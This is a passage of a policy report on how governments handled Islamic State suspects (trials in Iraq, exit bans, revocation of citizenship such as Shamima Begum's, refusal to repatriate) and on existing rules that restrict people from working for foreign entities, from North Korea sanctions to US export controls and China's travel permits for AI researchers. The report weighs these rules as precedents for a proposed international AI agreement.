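The clearest failure to prosecute concerns people already in custody. When Islamic State lost its last territory in 2019, thousands of its members and their families ended up in the custody of the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a Kurdish-led force backed by the United States. According to Devorah Margolin's *Iraq's Islamic State Trials* (The Washington Institute, September 2026), the SDF held more than 10,000 men and teenage boys in prisons and similar facilities, and most of the women and young children in two camps, Roj and al-Hol. Of the men and boys, roughly 5,000 were Syrian, 3,000 Iraqi and 2,000 of other nationalities.

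The SDF was not a government and had no legal authority to try its prisoners or deport them. It could only keep them until their home states took them back. Many refused for security and political reasons, and some stripped their nationals of citizenship. The arrangement was supposed to be temporary but lasted nearly seven years.

The evidence problem probably explains some of this reluctance. A minister who brought home a suspected fighter might see the case collapse, or might have to explain the suspect's release after a short sentence. Leaving him in Syria carried little risk for the minister. It did not obviously break paragraph 6 either, since that paragraph requires states to have laws, not to fetch suspects from abroad. The 2001 duty to bring terrorists to justice is harder to reconcile with years of detention without trial, but it does not specify which state must hold the trial.

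The arrangement broke down in January 2026, when the SDF lost ground to Syrian government forces. About 200 lower-level fighters escaped from the prison at Al-Shaddadi, according to an American official quoted in The Media Line's *Iraq To Prosecute ISIS Detainees Transferred From Syria Over Prison Security Concerns*, though government forces reportedly recaptured many of them. The United States began moving detainees to Iraq, and Newsmax's *Iraq* (2026), a Reuters report, put the possible total at 7,000. The United States ultimately moved more than 5,700 people in 23 days, according to The Syrian Observer's *Cross-Border Trials*. Iraq's Supreme Judicial Council announced that only Iraqi courts had jurisdiction over them, whatever their nationality.

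### Trials in Baghdad

Fakti.bg's *Iraq begins trials against 5,704 suspects of belonging to Islamic State* gives the judiciary's breakdown of the detainees as 3,497 Syrians, 474 Iraqis and 1,733 people from elsewhere. The US military counted 61 countries of origin during the transfer, while the Iraqi figures imply 67, probably because investigators later identified more of the prisoners. Syrians who joined Islamic State in Syria were not foreign terrorist fighters under the Council's definition, so at most about 2,200 of the 5,704 were.

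*Trials in Iraq under way for thousands of ISIS suspects* (Mahmoud, 2026) reports that the main trials of ISIS suspects in Iraq opened in November 2026, with six Syrians as the first defendants before the Karkh Criminal Court in Baghdad. Six French nationals had already gone on trial on 20 September, according to *French IS suspects stand trial in Iraq* (The New Indian Express, 2026). By November, Iraqi courts had convicted 16 of a group of 47 French detainees and sentenced most of the 16 to life in prison. This is one of the few groups for which the number of suspects, the number of convictions and the usual sentence are all known.

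Iraq's counter-terrorism law makes it a crime to belong to a terrorist organisation, so prosecutors do not have to prove why a man left France. The first Syrian defendants were charged with membership, and some also with fighting. Marwan Hami, a Syrian researcher, fears that detainees will be tried for membership alone, with no close examination of what each of them did. Iraq finished interrogating all 5,704 detainees by 1 September, an average of more than 25 a day since the transfers began. Human rights organisations have called Iraq's terrorism trials rushed and have questioned the evidence and the defendants' access to lawyers. The authorities reply that the defendants have had the necessary safeguards. Iraq also has the death penalty, which frightened at least one European family when the transfers began.

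Iraq's justice minister, Khalid Shawani, has said that Iraq will prosecute foreigners particularly where there is evidence that they took part in crimes on its territory or against its citizens, and will send the others home through diplomatic channels. It will not extradite anyone before the Iraqi proceedings are over. Foreigners it cannot convict will therefore need a government to take them in, and some of their home governments have refused to do so since 2019.

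## What did states do instead of prosecuting, and at what cost to rights?

Administrative measures were easier than trials for governments that lacked evidence or whose suspects were out of reach. A minister could cancel a passport on reasonable suspicion, often keeping the intelligence behind it secret, while a prosecutor had to prove in court what a traveller meant to do. According to *New SC Resolution 2178*, a commentary from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, states were already blocking travel documents and revoking citizenship when the Security Council voted in 2014. Some also banned people from leaving, and many later refused to bring their nationals home from Syria.

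### Stopping people from leaving

McKinney, Gower and McGuinness (2024), in *Deprivation of British citizenship and withdrawal of passports*, explain that the Home Secretary issues and can withdraw British passports under the royal prerogative, an executive power that needs no statute. Under an April 2013 policy, a withdrawal must be necessary and proportionate. The typical national security case involves someone who means to fight or train abroad and might come back able to mount an attack. He remains British but cannot easily travel. He has no right of appeal, though he can ask the Home Office to review its decision or the High Court to review whether it was lawful.

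Two British citizens, known as XH and AI, argued in court that Parliament had displaced the prerogative in 2011, when it passed a law allowing ministers to restrict the movements of terrorism suspects. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument in 2017, so ministers kept the power.

The Home Office withdrew or refused 97 passports on national security grounds between 2013 and 2023, including 24 in 2014 and none in 2023. Between 2014 and 2018, 13 of 48 internal reviews succeeded. Between 2019 and 2023, 32 of 40 did, perhaps because the danger had faded as Islamic State lost its territory. The Home Office can start a review itself, so these figures are not the success rate for people who complain.

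France's anti-terrorism act of November 2014 created an exit ban. The interior minister could forbid a French national to leave the country if there were serious reasons to think that he was going abroad to take part in terrorism, or that he was going to an area where terrorist groups operated and might return as a danger to the public. A ban lasted up to six months, and the minister could renew it up to a total of two years. A banned person had to hand over his passport and identity card, and faced up to three years in prison if he left or tried to leave. A man identified as Omar K. challenged the law. In October 2015 the Constitutional Council, which checks French statutes against the constitution, upheld it, noting the time limits and the banned person's access to a judge.

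The ban largely removes the difficulty of proving intent. Once the minister has issued a ban, a prosecutor needs to show only that the person knew of it and tried to travel. An administrative court, which can accept weaker evidence than a criminal court, instead considers what the person planned to do in Syria.

### Taking away citizenship

A British citizen without a passport still has the right to come home. Under section 40(2) of the British Nationality Act 1981, the Home Secretary can end that right by stripping a person's citizenship, if satisfied that this is "conducive to the public good". Ministers could use such powers only against naturalised citizens until 2003, when Parliament extended them to people born British who had a second nationality. In 2006 Parliament replaced the requirement of serious harm to the country's vital interests with the "public good" test.

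In 2002 a minister, Lord Filkin, promised the House of Lords that the government would not remove someone's citizenship instead of prosecuting them where the chief prosecutor thought there was enough evidence. The promise did not cover suspects against whom there was too little evidence, including many people in Syria. McKinney and colleagues count 222 orders removing citizenship on public-good grounds between 2010 and 2023, 104 of them in 2017. They quote the Institute of Race Relations, which found in 2022 that the vast majority of those affected were Muslim men of South Asian, Middle Eastern or North African heritage. The power cannot be used against someone who was born British and has no other nationality.

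Shamima Begum grew up in east London and had both British and Bangladeshi citizenship through her parents. In February 2015, aged 15, she travelled through Turkey to Syria, where she soon married an Islamic State fighter. She had three children, all of whom died. In February 2019, while she was in a camp in north-east Syria, Home Secretary Sajid Javid stripped her of British citizenship without warning because he believed her return would endanger national security.

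Begum appealed to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), a tribunal that can hear secret evidence. A special advocate sees that evidence and argues for the appellant, but may not discuss it with her. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could refuse to let Begum enter the country for her appeal, so she went ahead without giving evidence. SIAC found a credible suspicion that someone had trafficked her for sexual exploitation, but dismissed the appeal in 2023.

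The Court of Appeal's *Shamima Begum v The Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2024) summarises why three judges unanimously upheld the removal of Begum's citizenship. The minister had known that she might be a trafficking victim, and Parliament had left it to him to judge the risk she posed. She had no right to a warning, because a person who received one could return to Britain before the order took effect. The minister had not broken the rule against making people stateless, because she was still a Bangladeshi citizen in law, although the papers in front of him showed no realistic chance that Bangladesh would admit her. The judges accepted that people could argue that the decision was harsh, or that Begum had brought her misfortune on herself, but they had only to decide whether the decision was lawful.

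Begum's lawyers wanted to rely on Article 4 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids slavery and forced labour and requires states to protect trafficking victims. In the UK Supreme Court's *Permission to Appeal decision in the matter of Shamima Begum*, three justices refused to hear a further appeal and left any extension of Article 4 to the European Court of Human Rights. Begum applied to that court in December 2024. According to The Independent's *Mahmood ready to ‘robustly defend’ Begum citizenship decision to European judges*, the court has asked the British government whether Javid had a duty to consider possible trafficking before he revoked her citizenship.

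The Institute on Statelessness and Inclusion and International Commission of Jurists' *Third Party Intervention in the European Court of Human Rights* (2026) contains the critics' fullest reply to the British courts. The two organisations argue that a second nationality which exists only on paper should not count, and that stripping citizenship without a criminal trial punishes someone who has not been convicted. The second argument is legally weaker, because the Court of Appeal found no authority for extending the rule against punishing trafficking victims beyond criminal proceedings. But it fairly describes what happened to Begum, who lost more than many convicted terrorists do.

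Other appellants have won. Abu Hamza, a radical preacher born in Egypt, kept his British citizenship after a successful appeal. Hilal al-Jedda won in the Supreme Court in 2013 because losing his citizenship had left him stateless, but three weeks later the Home Secretary made a second deprivation order against him. In a case about two other men, the UK Supreme Court (2025) held that a person who wins an appeal counts as having been British all along. Parliament responded with a law that keeps a deprivation order in effect until the government has exhausted its appeals.

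### Refusing to bring people home

A government can leave its nationals abroad without using any special power. Two French couples asked their government to bring back their daughters and grandchildren from the camps in north-east Syria. French judges declined to rule because they considered the matter part of the conduct of foreign relations. The parents then applied to the European Court of Human Rights, relying on Protocol No. 4 to the European Convention, which protects a national's right to enter her own country.

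In September 2022 the court ruled in *H.F. and Others v. France* that the protocol gives no general right to repatriation. But in exceptional circumstances, such as a threat to a child's life, a state must give reasons for refusing and let an independent body check that the refusal was not arbitrary. France had done neither, so it had to reconsider the requests, but it did not have to grant them. The United Kingdom has never ratified the protocol, so Begum cannot rely on it.

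The UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism judged that conditions in the camps amounted to inhuman or degrading treatment, according to Just Security's *Judgement in the Begum Case*. Arab News' *What will happen to Europe's Daesh brides and their children* reports that about 15 British women and their 30 children were still in Al-Roj by late 2026, and that the Syrian government planned to close the camp in the new year. Westminster Brief's *Shamima Begum* quotes a minister who told the House of Lords that consular support was not available inside Syria and that the British government considered each request separately.

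Australia took back four women and nine children in May 2026. Its authorities charged two of the women with crimes against humanity, including owning a slave, and a third with terrorism offences. Four cases are too few to tell us much about the odds of prosecution elsewhere, but they show that a trial is possible after seven years in a camp. In *Accountability for Daesh crimes*, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights urged the government to prioritise prosecution where there is enough evidence, and warned that its piecemeal approach to bringing children home might breach international law.

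### The right to leave, clear crimes and the right to work

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the freedom to leave any country, including their own. States may restrict this freedom only by law and only when necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others. Any restriction must also be consistent with the other rights in the covenant, such as freedom from discrimination. A separate clause forbids states from arbitrarily depriving people of the right to enter their own country.

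The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, explained these conditions in its General Comment No. 27 in 1999. A restriction must be able to achieve its aim, be the least intrusive measure that would do so, and be proportionate to the interest it protects. The committee said that stopping someone from leaving merely because he holds state secrets would fail this test. An exit ban based on a person's own plans and limited to six months has a reasonable chance of passing. A ban on everyone in an occupation, such as AI research, would be much harder to defend.

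Article 15 of the same covenant bans retroactive criminal laws. The committee reads it as also requiring criminal laws to be clear and precise, and states may not suspend it even in an emergency. An offence of travelling for "terrorist" purposes can satisfy Article 15 if national law defines "terrorist" precisely enough. The Council left the definition to each state, so a state that adopts a vague one cannot easily blame the Council's wording.

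The right to work is in another treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. Article 6 protects everyone's opportunity to earn a living by work they freely choose or accept, but it does not guarantee anyone a particular job. Under Article 4, a state may limit the right only by law, in a way compatible with the nature of the right, and solely to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. Article 4 does not mention national security, though a government would surely argue that it forms part of the general welfare.

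This right hardly arose for people joining Islamic State, but European judges have considered bans on employment for security reasons. In 1999 Lithuania barred former officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, from government posts and many private jobs for ten years. In *Sidabras and Džiautas v. Lithuania* (2004), the Strasbourg court held that the private-sector ban was disproportionate discrimination affecting the two applicants' private lives. It accepted that a state may demand loyalty from its own officials, but not from people in private business. The court also noted that Lithuania had acted almost a decade after independence and had not closely defined the prohibited private jobs.

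The United States and China, which would lead the AI agreement that the MIRI team drafted, have different treaty duties. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so it has a treaty duty to respect the right to leave a country. China has only signed that covenant, but it has ratified the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which the United States has not, so it has a treaty duty to respect the right to work.

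### What governments did with an undefined crime

The Security Council is often criticized for not defining terrorism. *Terrorism and the Security Council* (Duffy and van den Herik, 2021) adds that the Council went on to press states to act against conduct further from any attack, such as incitement and travel. A vague term does more damage there, because there is no bomb or victim to show what the accused was really doing.

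Medical and charitable work suffered too. The UN Secretary-General reported in 2017 that some states had passed laws that could make it a crime to treat wounded members of groups they called terrorist. Clingendael expected charities to avoid regions where such groups operate, since charities could not easily prove that none of their money had reached the groups.

*Common Template, Diverse Agendas* (2021), a study of how Belarus and Ukraine carried out Resolution 2178, argues that countries with weak democratic institutions use the fight against terrorism as an excuse to suppress political opposition. The Council's demand for new offences coincided with the crisis over Crimea, which Russia annexed in March 2014. The study argues that the Belarusian and Ukrainian governments used the resolution as a shortcut to prosecute pro-Russian forces as terrorists.

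The argument is easier to accept for Ukraine, which was fighting those forces, than for Belarus, whose government was Russia's ally. Even in Ukraine, the resolution cannot have started the practice, because its government had named its campaign in the east an "anti-terrorist operation" in April 2014, five months before the Council voted. The resolution gave Ukraine a respectable international reason for something it was already doing. People who disagree about whether Ukraine was right to call its enemies terrorists will also disagree about whether this was abuse, and the Council gave them no definition that would settle it.

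Martin Scheinin, who had warned of such uses in 2014, called the resolution "a huge backlash" that wiped out thirteen years of piecemeal progress on human rights in the Council's work against terrorism. One of his successors as UN special rapporteur, Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, acknowledged that the Council now mentioned human rights regularly. But she objected that these mentions were general, unlike the detailed demands for coercive measures, and that no one checked whether states respected those rights. She has since contributed to the intervention in the Begum case.

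The resolution's defenders can reasonably point out that it calls for compliance with human rights law, and that the Council did not order states to strip citizenship, cancel passports or abandon people in camps. Britain's power to remove citizenship on public-good grounds dates from 2006 and its current passport policy from 2013, both before the resolution. Courts also reviewed all four kinds of measure, and judges in London and Strasbourg ruled against governments several times.

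Judicial review has been slow and narrow, however. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for the French families more than three years after Islamic State lost its last territory. British judges give great weight to the Home Secretary's view of the danger, and Turner's *The Begum Legacy* reports that the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the appeal of another woman who had lived under Islamic State. In a state without independent courts, the reference to human rights law would have had effect only if the government chose to honor it.

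### When a Council order meets a human rights treaty

Read literally, Article 103 puts Charter duties first, so a state obeying a binding Council decision could not be held responsible for breaching a human rights treaty. European courts have avoided that result several times, mostly in cases about people on the Council's sanctions lists.

The Council's sanctions committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001 as a suspected supporter of Al-Qaida. The European Union froze his assets without telling him why. A lower EU court ruled in 2005 that Article 103 prevented it from reviewing the freeze, except against the few rules of international law that no state may ever break. The European Court of Justice overturned that ruling in 2008. It held that it could not review the Council's resolution but had to review the EU regulation implementing it, because every EU act must respect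 fundamental rights. The court found that the regulation breached Kadi's rights to be heard, to judicial protection and to property. The EU listed him again with a short statement of reasons, and in 2013 the court found that the allegations lacked evidence.

*Kadi* settled the matter only within the EU's legal order. A member state that unfroze Kadi's money while he was still on the UN list would have complied with EU law but breached the UN Charter. Duffy and van den Herik nevertheless credit the judgments with pushing the Security Council to create the Ombudsperson for the Al-Qaida list. Attempts to extend the office's mandate to other sanctions have failed.

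Youssef Nada was an elderly businessman living in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of about 1.6 square kilometres surrounded by Switzerland. After the committee listed him in November 2001, Switzerland barred him from entering or crossing its territory, so for years he could hardly leave the enclave, even for medical treatment. Swiss investigators dropped their case against him in 2005, but he stayed on the list until 2009. Switzerland's highest court said that Article 103 left it no choice.

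The Strasbourg court disagreed in *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012). In Hilal al-Jedda's earlier case, it had presumed that the Council does not intend states to violate human rights unless the Council says so clearly. The sanctions in Nada's case clearly required a ban on entry and transit. But the court found that Switzerland had some latitude in applying the ban and had done too little to adapt it to his situation. Because Switzerland could have respected both the resolution and his right to private life, the judges did not have to decide which prevailed.

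*Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland* (2016) concerned an Iraqi whom the Council's committee had identified as head of finance for Saddam Hussein's secret services. The Council had ordered states to freeze such people's assets and transfer them to a fund for Iraq. Switzerland's courts checked only that his name was on the list. The Strasbourg court held that, since the resolution did not expressly exclude judicial review, Swiss judges should have checked that the listing was not arbitrary. Again it found no conflict, so it did not apply Article 103.

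In 2008 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Belgium had violated the right of a Belgian couple, Nabil Sayadi and Patricia Vinck, to leave the country. The UN Security Council had imposed the ban on their travel abroad, but Belgium had supplied their names for its sanctions list. The committee's findings do not bind states as a court judgment would.

Each of these decisions depended on a gap in the Council's order or on the state's own role. A more exact order leaves judges less room to find a gap. The clearest order restricting movement in Resolution 2178 is the duty to refuse entry and transit to suspected fighters. A government that bans a national from leaving or strips her of citizenship does so by choice, so it cannot rely on Article 103 and has to justify the measure under human rights treaties as it would any other.

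## Which rules already stop people working for foreign enterprises?

Resolution 2178 made a journey into a crime, but governments also have rules that restrict some foreign jobs directly.

The oldest of these rules concern soldiers. Under the United Kingdom's Foreign Enlistment Act of 1870, a British subject needs a licence from the Crown to join the forces of a foreign state that is at war with a country at peace with Britain. The maximum sentence is two years, but no court seems to have convicted anyone of enlisting. In February 2022 the foreign secretary, Liz Truss, said she would support Britons who went to fight for Ukraine. South Africa's stricter 1998 law bans mercenary activity and requires state approval for other military help abroad. Its best-known defendant, Mark Thatcher, pleaded guilty in 2005 over a helicopter for a planned coup in Equatorial Guinea and received a fine and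 a suspended sentence. A 1989 UN convention defines a mercenary partly by his desire for private gain, which is hard to prove. Only about three dozen states have joined it, including none of the Security Council's permanent members.

These laws do not affect civilian experts. In 2006, the Security Council imposed its first large-scale restrictions on what such experts could do for a foreign government, as part of its sanctions on North Korea and Iran.

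### North Korea: services, crews and classrooms

Paragraph 8(c) of Security Council Resolution 1718, adopted five days after North Korea's first nuclear test, requires every state to prevent its nationals anywhere, and anyone on its territory, from giving North Korea technical training, advice, services or assistance related to nuclear, missile and other prohibited weapons goods. The paragraph does not mention employment, but an engineer working for a North Korean missile factory would be providing technical services. His state must stop him whatever his motive, even if he stays home and sends his advice by email.

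In 2016 the Council added a rule about ordinary jobs. The UN Security Council's *Draft resolution* (2016), an American text that the Council adopted unanimously as Resolution 2270, told states to bar their nationals and people on their territory from "providing crew services" to North Korea. A state could allow exceptions by notifying the Council's sanctions committee in advance and showing that the work was only for people's livelihoods. Nine months later, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2321* (2016) required the committee to approve each exception beforehand. A Greek ship's engineer now needs a UN committee's approval to work on a North Korean freighter, even if it carries only rice. This is probably the closest the Council has come to a personnel ban, because otherwise harmless work is unlawful only because of who the employer is.

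Resolution 2270 also requires states to stop specialised teaching of North Koreans, on their territory or by their nationals, in subjects that could help the nuclear or missile programmes. In 2009 the Council had only called on states to do this. The subjects include nuclear engineering and "advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences". Resolution 2321 added several more, such as advanced materials science. The EU's version, as reproduced by the legal database Better Regulation, keeps some of the softer 2009 wording, asking member states to "exercise vigilance and prevent" the teaching.

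Paragraph 11 of UN Security Council Resolution 2321 requires states to suspend scientific and technical cooperation with anyone officially sponsored by or representing North Korea, apart from medical exchanges. Projects in nuclear science, aerospace and advanced manufacturing can be exempted only if the Council's sanctions committee finds that they will not help North Korea's weapons programmes. The committee works by consensus, so any Council member can block a project in these fields. In other fields, the state taking part can make that finding itself, but must tell the committee first.

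The resolutions tell states to "prevent" or "prohibit" the conduct but do not set penalties, so a state can use licences, visa refusals or fines as well as prison. American law is among the strictest, since it treats teaching a North Korean as an export of services. Virgil Griffith, an American programmer, gave a talk about cryptocurrency in Pyongyang in 2019 after the State Department had refused him permission to go. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to break US sanctions and was sentenced to 63 months in prison. American sanctions on North Korea are much wider than the Council's, so many other countries would probably not have prosecuted him. He was also easy to catch because he returned to the United States.

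For years a UN panel of experts was the main check on other governments. In 2016, for example, it reported that a UN-affiliated centre in India had taught space science to North Korean students. A Russian veto in March 2024 ended the panel's work after 14 years, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). The duties remain, but states that want to monitor compliance have had to organise it themselves outside the UN.

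### Iran: a rule that may or may not exist

Paragraph 6 of Resolution 1737, which the Council adopted on Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006, requires states to prevent technical assistance and training related to the nuclear and missile goods that the resolution prohibits. Paragraph 17 only "calls upon" states to be vigilant and prevent the specialised teaching of Iranians. Iranian students therefore never faced a binding Council ban of the kind that North Koreans have faced since 2016.

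States differed in how they applied paragraph 17. In 2007 the United Kingdom introduced a certificate that many foreign students, not just Iranians, need before they can study certain sensitive subjects, and it later extended the scheme to researchers. The Netherlands instead barred Iranian nationals from some nuclear sites and courses unless a minister exempted them. In 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination, because the resolution let the government choose how to comply and the government had not justified using nationality as the criterion. The Strasbourg court found the same failure to justify a choice in Youssef Nada's case.

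The Council lifted these measures after the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, but included a procedure for restoring them. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* explains that a party to the deal begins the procedure by notifying the Council of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions then return automatically unless the Council votes within 30 days to continue the relief. A veto of that resolution would therefore restore the sanctions, so Russia or China could not use one to protect Iran.

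Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025, and they say the sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia and China say the three countries had no right to use it because they and the United States had broken the deal first. Iran says all the measures expired on 18 October 2025, and it repeated this in a letter of 2 December 2026, according to the Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office says in *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate, UN sanctions* that the sanctions bind every member state. Britain and Russia would therefore disagree about whether Russia is breaking a Council decision if a Russian engineer repairs Iranian centrifuges today.

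No UN body can settle the matter. The sanctions committee has no chair and cannot work. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension for the panel of experts on Iran, although 11 of the 15 Council members voted for it. Two weeks later the American ambassador said that the United States would seek an independent panel outside the Council, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). A personnel ban on AI work would have the same weakness. A permanent member that changed its mind after voting for the ban could not repeal it alone, but it could stop the UN from checking whether anyone obeyed.

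### The US persons rule

American export controls usually apply to goods and technology, but some also apply to people. Learn Export Compliance's *Update on Restrictions on U.S. Persons Activities Under the Biden Administration* explains that Congress, in a 2018 law, directed the president to control certain activities of "U.S. persons" wherever they are. The term covers American citizens, permanent residents, some refugees, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States.

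According to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Don't forget expansion under US export controls of restrictions on US persons*, US export controls had for years forbidden US persons to support the spread of nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons. In 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, widened the rules, which now also cover work for military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries.

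*Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, in the eCFR, an online edition of federal regulations, bars a US person without a licence from BIS from performing "any contract, service, or employment" that he knows may assist one of these uses (text as of August 2026). In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a prosecutor would not have to show that an engineer wanted China to have a better missile, only that he knew where his work was probably going. In May 2025 BIS warned that these provisions could apply to people who help train AI models for Chinese organisations if they know the models are for weapons or military intelligence. Some AI jobs abroad are therefore already illegal for Americans without a licence.

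In October 2022 BIS added controls on advanced chips. They apply to work connected with factories that make the most advanced chips in China, Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes, and to certain chip-making equipment sent anywhere in those countries. The controls are narrower than a ban on Americans working in the Chinese chip industry, which is how many people read them. They cover shipping or transferring items, facilitating this, and servicing them, even if the items have no American content. The word "employment" does not appear in this part of the rules. BIS has limited it to people who authorise or make deliveries or service the equipment, and has excluded clerical staff, published information and fundamental research. It therefore does not cover an American who manages a Shanghai factory's finances, but it may well cover one who brings in unpublished process technology,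 since technology counts as an "item".

Whether the work is lawful can also depend on the employer. The chip controls do not apply to Americans employed by a company based in the United States or an allied country, unless it is majority-owned by a company from China or another embargoed country. An American employed by a Dutch equipment maker may therefore service a machine in Shanghai without a licence under this rule, while an American employed by a Chinese company may need one for the same machine. BIS gives the example of a freelancer who needs a licence for one client but not for another.

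BIS reviews most licence applications for Chinese-owned factories with a presumption of denial, and it rejects applications for work that would make a material contribution to weapons. Officials can also tell an individual that his activity needs a licence, and can do so orally if they confirm it in writing within two working days. This lets BIS extend the rule quickly but gives that person little warning.

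Deliberate violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to 1 million dollars, and BIS can impose civil penalties for lesser violations. There appears to be no public record of an individual being convicted under the chip provisions, but companies reacted within days. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers while it studied the rule. American equipment makers withdrew employees from Yangtze Memory, a Chinese memory-chip maker, which also reportedly asked some of its own American staff to leave.

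Executives of Chinese chip companies had a harder choice. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens in senior positions at 16 listed companies in October 2022. Some left or changed jobs. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, kept his post, and by 2025 the company listed him as a Chinese national. An engineer who gives up American citizenship and lives abroad is no longer a US person, so the rule can stop covering the people most committed to the foreign company. The available evidence is better on how employers behaved than on how much the departures slowed Chinese chip-making, because BIS restricted equipment and software at the same time.

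### Former spies and former pilots

The United States applies stricter rules to people who have held secrets. From 2016, several former employees of American intelligence agencies worked for DarkMatter, a company in the United Arab Emirates, on hacking operations for the Emirati government. Some had moved there from an American contractor whose State Department licence did not cover them at DarkMatter. Under arms export rules, an American who gives a foreign client certain military or intelligence help is exporting a "defense service" and needs permission, even if no hardware crosses a border.

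In September 2021 three of the men, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, agreed with the Justice Department to pay about $1.7 million between them, cooperate with investigators, never again hold an American security clearance and accept limits on their future work. In return, the department suspended charges that they had broken arms export and computer crime laws. Nobody went to prison, although investigators had unusually good evidence of who had worked for whom.

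Congress responded in 2022 with a law that restricts who former intelligence staff can work for. For 30 months after leaving a designated intelligence post, a person may not do national security, intelligence or military work for a foreign government, or for a company that such a government controls or largely finances. The ban is permanent for six countries, including China and Russia. The Director of National Intelligence can waive the 30-month ban, and people who break the law face up to five years in prison. The Justice Department no longer has to prove that someone's work for a client was a defence service, only what post he held, who employed him and roughly what field he worked in. There seem to be no public convictions so far, which could mean that the law deters people or that nobody enforces it.

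Australia passed the Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets Act in 2024, after reports in 2022 that China was recruiting former Western military pilots as instructors, partly through a flying school in South Africa. The Act has two main offences, each with a maximum of 20 years in prison. The first applies to former defence staff, who need authorisation to work for a foreign military or government body. The second applies to other Australian citizens and permanent residents, who may take such jobs but need authorisation to train a foreign military in tactics or in the use of listed military technology.

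The defence minister must refuse authorisation if he reasonably believes that the work would harm Australia's security, defence or international relations. The minister can exempt groups of former staff. Work for close allies such as the United States and New Zealand needs no authorisation. No conviction under the act appears to be public yet.

The case of Daniel Duggan shows what happens without such a law. American prosecutors accuse Duggan, a former US Marine pilot who became an Australian citizen, of training Chinese military pilots in South Africa more than a decade ago, which he denies. Australian police arrested him at the Americans' request in October 2022, and the attorney-general approved his extradition in December 2024. He challenged the extradition in court, where his lawyers argued that the conduct had not been a crime in Australia at the time. An Australian who trained Chinese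 military pilots without authorisation would find it hard to make that argument today.

### China's travel permits for AI staff

China is the only country known to restrict the movements of AI specialists as such, and its controls apply to travel, before any job abroad begins. According to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*, the first step came in March 2025, when Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States for fear of data leaks, theft and poaching. By May 2026, founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before travelling abroad, according to a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*.

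China had long applied such travel limits to nuclear scientists, prominent academics and managers of state companies, but extending them to private companies was new. Officials choose people for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. By September the authorities had also begun requiring approval for the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Researchers are more likely to come back if their families have to stay behind.

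New rules on exit bans also took effect on 15 September 2026. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that they allow the government to stop citizens from leaving if it considers them a danger to "industrial or technological security". *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans* (Pandey, 2026) explains that the grounds include breaking technology export rules and taking part in illegal activities overseas. Analysts have worried about how broad these grounds are. The bans have a published legal basis, whereas the approval system for AI staff is known mainly from anonymous sources, and the industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions. The approval system has no public list of the people concerned, no published test for approval and no known penalty for someone who leaves without it.

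The best-documented case involves Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore. Meta bought it for $2 billion. While Chinese officials investigated the purchase, they reportedly barred two of the company's founders from leaving China, and the government eventually ordered Meta to undo the deal. The government could still restrict the founders after the company moved because they were in China when it objected.

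Bloomberg's sources say the policy is meant to prevent technology leaks, but its reporters note that engineers who want an international career may leave earlier, before they are important enough for the government to stop them. China would still start with an advantage if it joined an AI agreement, because it already has a system for keeping its leading researchers at home. The system would need little change to serve the agreement, though the government could also easily use it for purposes that the other members would never have accepted.

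### Comparing the rules

The table classifies each rule by what makes the conduct unlawful. A purpose-based rule depends on what the work or journey is for, including a use the person knows about but does not intend. An employer-based rule depends on whom the person works for, and a skill-based rule on the expertise they have or pass on. Several rules combine two of these tests. None of the rules requires every state to stop its nationals from taking skilled research jobs at private foreign companies, as a duty aimed at frontier AI labs would have to. The crew services rule applies to every state, and the Australian and American laws refer to jobs.

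| Rule | What it depends on | Crime or licence | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel offence, Resolution 2178 | Purpose | Crime | Universal |
| UK Foreign Enlistment Act 1870 | Employer | Crime without a licence | National |
| Technical services to North Korea, Resolution 1718 | Purpose and skill | Each state chooses | Universal |
| Crew services to North Korea, Resolutions 2270 and 2321 | Employer | Prohibited unless the UN committee approves | Universal |
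| Teaching North Koreans, Resolution 2270 | Skill | Each state chooses | Universal |
| Technical assistance to Iran, Resolution 1737 | Purpose and skill | Each state chooses | Universal, if still in force |
| US persons rule, weapons and military intelligence | Purpose | Licence, with criminal penalties | National |
| US persons rule, advanced chips | Purpose and employer | Licence, with criminal penalties | National |
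| US arms export rules (DarkMatter) | Skill | Licence, with criminal penalties | National |
| US law on former intelligence staff, 2022 | Employer and former post | Crime, with waivers | National |
| Australian law, former defence staff | Employer and former post | Crime without authorisation | National |
| Australian law, other citizens and residents | Employer and skill | Crime without authorisation | National |
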